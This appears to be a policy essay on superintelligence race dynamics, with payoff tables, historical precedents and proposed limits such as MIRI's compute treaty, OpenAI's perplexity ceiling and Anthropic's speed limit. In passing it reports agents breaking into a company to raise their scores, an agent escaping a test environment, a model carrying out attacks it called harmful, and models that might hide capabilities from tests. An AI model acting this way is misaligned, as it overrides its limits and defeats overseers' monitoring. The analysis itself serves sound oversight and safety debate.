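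A more careful version of the argument is only that restraint cannot last forever. Chips and training methods keep improving, so many more organisations may be able to train a dangerous model in 20 years, and any ban would have to become stricter over time. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban could be permanent, but not to dismiss a shorter delay, which is the best option in many of Bostrom's calculations.

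No single company can stop development, and probably no single country can either. The United States comes closest, because most frontier labs are there and American companies design most of the best chips. But a single country can still delay the technology or make it easier for others to hold back.

The claim about the first builder assumes that the builder will keep control of the system. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 10 to you if your country controls it, 6 if a rival does, and nothing if nobody does. If your country hurries and has a 50% chance of losing control, its project is worth 5 on average. If the rival works carefully and has a 10% chance of losing control, its project is worth 5.4, so you would be better off if the rival finished first. The inevitability argument usually assumes that the rival is the careless one.

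The claim also assumes that the first builder's lead will be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes disagreement about this. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead.

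### A race between two players

A simple game shows why countries might race even if both would rather not. Suppose two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You get 6, rival gets 6 | You get 0, rival gets 10 |
| **You race** | You get 10, rival gets 0 | You get 5, rival gets 5 |

If either country races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead.

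If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Holding back is worth 6, so racing is better only when *p* is below 4/110, or about 3.6%.

If the rival races, you face the risk of catastrophe whatever you do. Racing is worth 5 − 105*p* and holding back is worth −100*p*. Racing is better by 5(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

| Risk of catastrophe | You race alone | Both race | Only the rival races | How sure you must be that the rival will hold back |
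|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 3.95 | −1 | No amount of trust is enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −0.25 | −5 | 76% |
| 10% | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | 39% |
| 20% | −12 | −16 | −20 | 18% |

When the risk is below 3.6%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Trust doesn't help, because a country would still race even if it were certain its rival wouldn't. Only changing the payoffs would help, for example by penalizing racing.

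Above 3.6%, the game becomes the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe. Each country wants to hold back if the other will, and the more dangerous they think the race is, the less they need to trust each other. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is just above this threshold, so a fairly small disagreement about the risk can change the kind of game the countries are playing.

The two countries may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 1%, it will race whatever the other does. If the other puts it at 10%, it would prefer restraint, but its best response to a rival that is certain to race is to race too. One government that thinks the risk is low is therefore enough to start a race. To prevent it, someone would have to convince that government that the risk is higher, because reassurance about its rival's intentions would not change its decision.

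The payoffs are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice only when the risk was below 0.4%.

#### What the game leaves out

The game is set up so that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. If competition makes developers careless, the risk might be 5% with one country racing and 10% with two. Holding back while the rival races would then be worth −5 and joining in −5.5, so holding back would be the better choice even for a country acting alone.

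It also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If the winner shared its medicines and left other countries alone, losing could be worth more than the 5 points each country gets from a joint race, and a country would then have no reason to join one.

Real governments choose more than once, so they can slow down a little, see whether the other side does the same, and speed up again if it cheats. This makes cooperation easier as long as they can detect cheating. But in an early model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, information can also do harm, because competitors who know how close their rivals are may cut corners on safety.

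Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other. In their model, a state that pauses moves more slowly but more safely, so a state with a large lead can pause and still win. They set the risk from racing at 15%, and find four possible situations:

| Situation | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be extremely costly |
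| Trust | Both pause if each believes the other will | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being left behind |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | The state behind sees a chance to overtake and worries less about a catastrophe |
| Preemption | Both race | The two are nearly level, and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

A joint pause is easier to sustain if winning the race brings a smaller advantage, or if the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. This shows that a selfish state could rationally accept a moratorium, but not that the United States or China is in that position. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though they expect it to grow as people take the risk more seriously. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

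Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, denies that the labs face this kind of problem. A factory can pollute a river and leave other people to suffer, but a lab's staff would die with everyone else. Barnett concludes that labs race because they disagree about facts, such as how quickly risk rises with capability, rather than because each gains by cheating on the others.

The game partly supports this, since beliefs about risk decide whether anyone wants to race against a rival that holds back. But fear of the rival can keep a race going even when both sides agree that it is dangerous. A lab's founders would also gain far more than most people from winning, while in a catastrophe they would each lose one life, like everyone else. They could therefore rationally accept a risk that the public would not.

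### Whether one side should hold back alone

Shulman opposes a pause by the United States alone, but would support an international agreement to slow down. He argues that the leader in a close race has less time to spend on safety before being overtaken. If the United States led by 12 months and stopped for nine while China continued, it would have only three months left when it most needed to test its systems. He compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and then facing threats from Russia and China.

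A commenter who posts as Larks described three ways a unilateral pause might not have this effect:

- The other country might get so far ahead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before.
- It might feel less need to hurry, and pause too.
- It might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Shulman thought China was unlikely to pull far ahead or to pause in response. He accepted that China might slow down if it had less to copy, but still expected the gap to shrink.

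Larks also suggested imagining that China had credibly announced a pause. Americans would probably be delighted, and some of their reasons would apply equally to a pause by the United States. For example, a pause by either country would give the other one fewer reason to rush.

Shulman's objection applies to a pause that comes too early and that nobody else joins. It does not support racing as fast as possible, because a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of the extra time to work on safety.

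### Precedents of restraint

Sharpe cites human cloning, biological weapons and nuclear testing as evidence that people can decide against a dangerous technology, though he admits the comparisons are imperfect.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted without a complete set of laws. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Later that year UNESCO declared that countries should not permit the reproductive cloning of people, and dozens of countries later banned it, although the United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

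The taboo on human cloning is the clearest success of the three, but it was also the easiest to achieve. Cloning a person is difficult (Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), few people want it, and it gives a country no military or economic advantage. AI companies, by contrast, expect enormous profits. A similar taboo failed in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but punishing someone after they have launched a dangerous superintelligence would be little use.

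**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat.

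People who think development is inevitable can point out that the Soviet Union cheated. Cheating did not bring it victory, because the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Unilateral restraint was fairly safe because the Soviet Union had little to gain by cheating. Restraint would be much riskier if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage.

AI may be easier to inspect than biological weapons. A biological weapons programme can look like a vaccine laboratory, whereas a data centre that trains leading models uses as much electricity as a city. But inspectors who found the building might still not know what its chips were computing, and they could easily miss a better training method.

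**Nuclear weapons.** The Manhattan Project shows the danger of racing against an imagined rival. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and Allied investigators had good evidence of this by late 1944. The United States carried on and tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

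The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own in 1949. The United States had not managed to dictate terms to the Soviet Union during those years. This is some evidence against the claim that the first builder decides everything, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because early bombs were few and could not design better bombs.

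Governments were more successful at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Treaties, inspections and American promises to defend allies contributed. South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

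AI depends on advanced chips much as nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, and a few suppliers control each. But enriched uranium has few uses outside power stations and weapons, whereas businesses everywhere want the chips. Countries also showed restraint with nuclear weapons after Hiroshima had shown what they could do, while people may not get another chance after the first disaster caused by a superintelligence.

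The three cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. But none involved a technology that was both very profitable and possibly decisive in war, as superintelligence might be.

### The United States and China

American officials and executives often say that a race is already under way. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

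It is less clear that China is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues argue that it does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. But Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than government policy, but the American race also consists mostly of companies pursuing their own ambitions.

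The United States could create the race it fears by misjudging China or by racing openly. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would be dangerous even if nobody lost control of AI. It could push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A country that thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first.

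#### Chips and distillation

The United States is trying to slow China's AI development. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them, through data centres overseas. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to limit their access to large amounts of computing power in those centres. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the US government accuses China of copying American AI this way, which China denies.

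The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that these measures are working to some extent. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Better defences against distillation have helped delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely.

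These accounts come from unnamed people and describe delays of months. Chinese companies are also adapting. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had ordered few of the best American chips they can still buy because China is trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is probably many years behind.

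The delays are evidence against the claim that AI will advance at the same pace whatever governments do. They also support Larks's point about copying. If Chinese labs struggle when they can't learn from American models, a pause in the United States would slow them too, although they would still catch up with the paused American labs.

Chip controls can lengthen the American lead, but the United States probably won't use the extra time for safety. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The controls may also convince China that it needs to race.

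#### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China are competing, but at a summit in Washington in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

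The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the talks are not specifically about superintelligence. The Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but China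 is behind, so it also has a selfish reason to favour rules that restrain the country ahead.

None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become. A warning channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. In the two-player game, closer estimates could matter more than a promise, because a country that thinks the risk is below 3.6% would break the promise. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

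### Inevitability as a political story

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the important question is who benefits when people believe that AGI is inevitable. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that the labs do. They warn that superintelligence could be catastrophic, then say they must build it before someone less responsible does. In his view, the warning makes them seem indispensable, and the race gives them an excuse to avoid public oversight.

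O'Sullivan argues that the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Investors pay for AGI because it seems near, and researchers go where the funding is, which leaves other kinds of AI short of money. Governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. He adds that forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century, which is soon enough to justify spending now but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. He says people give too little attention to present harms, such as the algorithms that track warehouse workers' movements.

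The two-player game shows another way the prediction could come true. If the risk is 5%, a country should hold back only if it is more than 76% sure that its rival will too. Leaders who constantly hear that China will never stop are unlikely to be that sure, so they will race. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made a similar point when Sharpe called a pause on all frontier development unfeasible for now. She replied that campaigners who call a pause unrealistic make it less realistic. Sharpe prefers agreeing in advance on warning signs that would trigger a global pause.

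The best reply to O'Sullivan is that an argument can suit the labs and still be correct. The labs benefit from the belief that China would carry on without them, but that isn't evidence of what China would do. Shulman's case against a unilateral pause, for example, is no weaker because labs have also made it.

O'Sullivan also treats warnings about superintelligence and claims that it is inevitable as parts of the same story, but many people who give these warnings deny that it is inevitable. Yudkowsky, whose ideas O'Sullivan traces at length, wants to stop development altogether, and Bengio signed the call for a prohibition.

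His point about forecasts is weaker than it was, though a date that always stays 20 years away does deserve suspicion. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time left until AGI have fallen quickly, and many people now expect it within a decade. Models that do a day's skilled work are also better evidence of progress than anything earlier forecasters had.

O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to show that their systems are safe before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction from AI want the same things, so his remedies are closer to his opponents' than his tone suggests. Governments could adopt both without settling whether the labs' warnings are sincere.

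## Proposed limits on superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so governments or labs that decided to limit its development would have to restrict something they can observe beforehand, such as the computing power used to train a model.

By December 2026 there were four main kinds of proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to prohibit superintelligence. OpenAI proposes a ceiling on capability. Anthropic has adopted a speed limit on using new models to build their successors, and Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its models.

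| Limit | What it restricts | How to measure it | Who enforces it | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (MIRI) | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Computing power used in training | A coalition led by the United States and China | A safe way to build superintelligence |
| Capability ceiling (OpenAI) | How capable models become | Perplexity and other measurements | Nobody named | Better safeguards, especially monitoring |
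| Speed limit (Anthropic) | Use of a new model to develop later ones | Days since training ended | Anthropic, or the law if Congress acts | The end of the waiting period |
| Design rule (Microsoft) | How a model behaves | Compliance with a written code | Microsoft | Nothing, unless Microsoft revises the code |

### A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI's design is the most detailed of the four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains how it would work and includes a full draft treaty as an appendix. They presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as a practical version of the ban that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for.

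The treaty would limit training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Anyone may go ahead |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer needs approval and must accept monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may go ahead |

Some existing models were trained with more operations than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about four times as many, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows what scale would be dangerous. Algorithms also keep improving, so a model trained at the limit in a few years could be much more capable than one trained at the same limit today.

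Governments could check compliance because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The coalition would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones as manufacturers produce them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could show whether their owners were training a new model or only running an old one.

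Under the proposed limits, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, they would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the prohibited level. A single hidden cluster would therefore be nearly useless for frontier training. But someone who spent $50 million on 100 such clusters and linked them efficiently could reach the prohibited level in about a week, so inspectors would also have to find secret networks.

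A cap on computing power would gradually lose its effect if researchers kept finding better methods. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues want to keep these restrictions narrow, and expect governments to draw on their experience restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips that nobody monitors.

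The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and could impose sanctions if they refused.

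The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence without risking catastrophe, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful AI and America's lead in the field, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still favor the ban because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet, and suggest introducing it in stages.

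A pause of decades is longer than nearly all the delays that Bostrom's calculations favour, but those calculations give no weight to future generations.

### OpenAI's ceiling

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles from Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November. Labs should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and could relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

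#### Perplexity

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. If it gave those *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

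perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

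Labs usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 is a log-perplexity of 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is 0.69.

Pachocki proposes that labs agree on a limit on training and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI passes a concrete milestone, possibly a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's own test falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

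OpenAI has published scores for 13 models on code that it kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these scores for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

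*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that OpenAI's way of measuring may have produced the apparent acceleration in the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test used little data.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it also falls when a developer finds a way to learn more from the same computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers it for this reason, since such gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. Developers can also use perplexity as a general warning without having to guess which dangerous abilities to test for.

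#### Objections to the ceiling

OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, dismissed the proposal as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". The criticism is fair for now, because Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a limit. But the figures he has published help competitors see where OpenAI stands, and nobody could set a numerical limit without figures like these.

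Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which a Japanese news site summarises (oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026)):

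- It misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the score by adjusting how they train the model or format the test.
- A limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan also says that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, because each company tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that the comparison is difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If the model splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although the model predicted the word no better. Labs could remove these differences by averaging over characters and using a shared test. Neither change would address Kaplan's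 objection about reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's speed limit

A speed limit would let AI become more capable but stop it from improving too quickly. It would mainly target recursive self-improvement. The best evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research comes from METR.

#### METR's finding

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

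The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may therefore have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

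METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Choosing which experiments are worth running may be much harder to automate.

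#### The waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader control of the pace of frontier AI. He still opposes a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible, would deprive people of great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

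Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January, he would extend it.

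A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. The table shows how much longer each generation of models would take if researchers needed the newest model and could do nothing useful while they waited:

| Time to develop a generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 8% longer | 49% longer |
| One month | 47% longer | 4 times as long |
| One week | 3 times as long | 14 times as long |

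The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. At today's pace, a 14-day wait would hardly slow Anthropic, but it would achieve Amodei's stated aim of preventing a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Fourteen days for each generation would add only 12 weeks, while 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months.

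Even the longer wait would help only if somebody used the time well, because it ends automatically whether or not the lab has learned anything about the model's safety. Amodei's law could fix this if it let evaluators extend the wait, but Anthropic's present rule depends on the company's own judgement.

### Microsoft's design rule

Microsoft would restrict what AI does instead of how capable it becomes. In November 2025 it set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as advanced AI that serves people (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*).

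Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. Suleyman calls it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

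THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to get around the rules. For example, an agent that needs a file to finish a report but does not have permission to open it should leave the report unfinished instead of looking for someone's password.

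This rule addresses the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, where agents attacked a company to improve their scores. It lets AI keep pursuing goals on its own, unlike the non-agentic designs that Bengio and others propose. AI would therefore remain more useful than under those designs, but the rule would depend more on alignment.

Writing a code does not ensure that models will follow it. In tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 carried out attacks of a kind it often described as harmful. Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training when it published the draft, so there is no evidence that its models will do better. Unlike the treaty, the code concerns how freely a superintelligence should act, on the assumption that building one is acceptable.

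### A model that improves without growing

A hard case for all four limits is a model that is no larger than its predecessor but much more capable. Its developer might have improved it with reinforcement learning after pretraining, or connected it to tools such as a search engine and software for running experiments.

Labs have already produced such models through later training. The figures that Kaplan cites, as oaoage reports them, compare log-perplexity with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index:

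| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

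A ceiling could slow progress despite these examples. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models whose perplexity stays the same improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a ceiling would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if labs put all their effort into the methods that a ceiling still allows.

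The treaty would cover training after pretraining more effectively because it limits total operations. Suppose a model used 8 × 10²³ operations in pretraining. If reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10²³, the total passes 10²⁴ and the training is illegal. If it adds only 10²³, the total stays within the limit, though the developer needs approval. But inspectors could miss some of this training, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model on practice problems, which can look like ordinary use.

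Adding tools requires little or no training, so the treaty's threshold would not stop it. The ban on research might stop it if governments decided that work on such tools advanced frontier AI.

Anthropic's waiting period would apply to a model that advanced the frontier through later training. The company could still build and sell the model, but could not use it for capability research for 14 days. If the company added tools to a model whose 14 days had already passed, the current wording does not clearly require another wait. Microsoft's code would apply to the model in both cases, but would not limit its ability.

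| Limit | Improvement through later training | Improvement through added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stops it if the total passes 10²⁴ operations | Stops it only if the research ban covers it |
| Perplexity ceiling | Misses it | Misses it |
| Speed limit | Delays the model's use in capability research | Probably misses it |
| Design rule | Governs behaviour, not capability | Governs behaviour, not capability |

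The treaty therefore has the best chance of stopping the model, but only if its developer used a great deal of computing power. Catching the model in every version of the case would require testing the finished system, and retesting it whenever the developer added training or tools. Pachocki allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity, and Amodei's proposed law includes testing. Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Such tests would have shown that o3 was a large advance, but they might miss a future model that recognised the test and concealed what it could do.

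### Whether these limits serve the companies that propose them

The ceiling, the speed limit and the design rule all come from companies that sell AI. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. If they all slowed equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

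Some safety rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for its own benefit. He adds in his November essay that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". These are the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period, which suggests investors didn't expect the wait to cost much, although one morning's price is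 weak evidence.

A better reply is that some of these limits would restrict the leader most. Suppose the leading lab has a log-perplexity of 0.75, a rival has 0.85, and both agree not to go below 0.70. The leader would reach the limit first and have to stop, and the rival could then catch up. Similarly, Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a lab that adopted the same rule but stayed behind would never have to wait.

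A limit proposed by campaigners can also help incumbents. MIRI's treaty would stop the frontier labs from building more powerful models, but it would also stop newcomers from training anything as large as the models already on sale. The companies that own those models could keep selling them without fear of a better competitor. Governments might have to control prices or require wide access to prevent this.

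Karpf's question about who should regulate the industry remains even if the companies are sincere. Amodei's answer is legislation and evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

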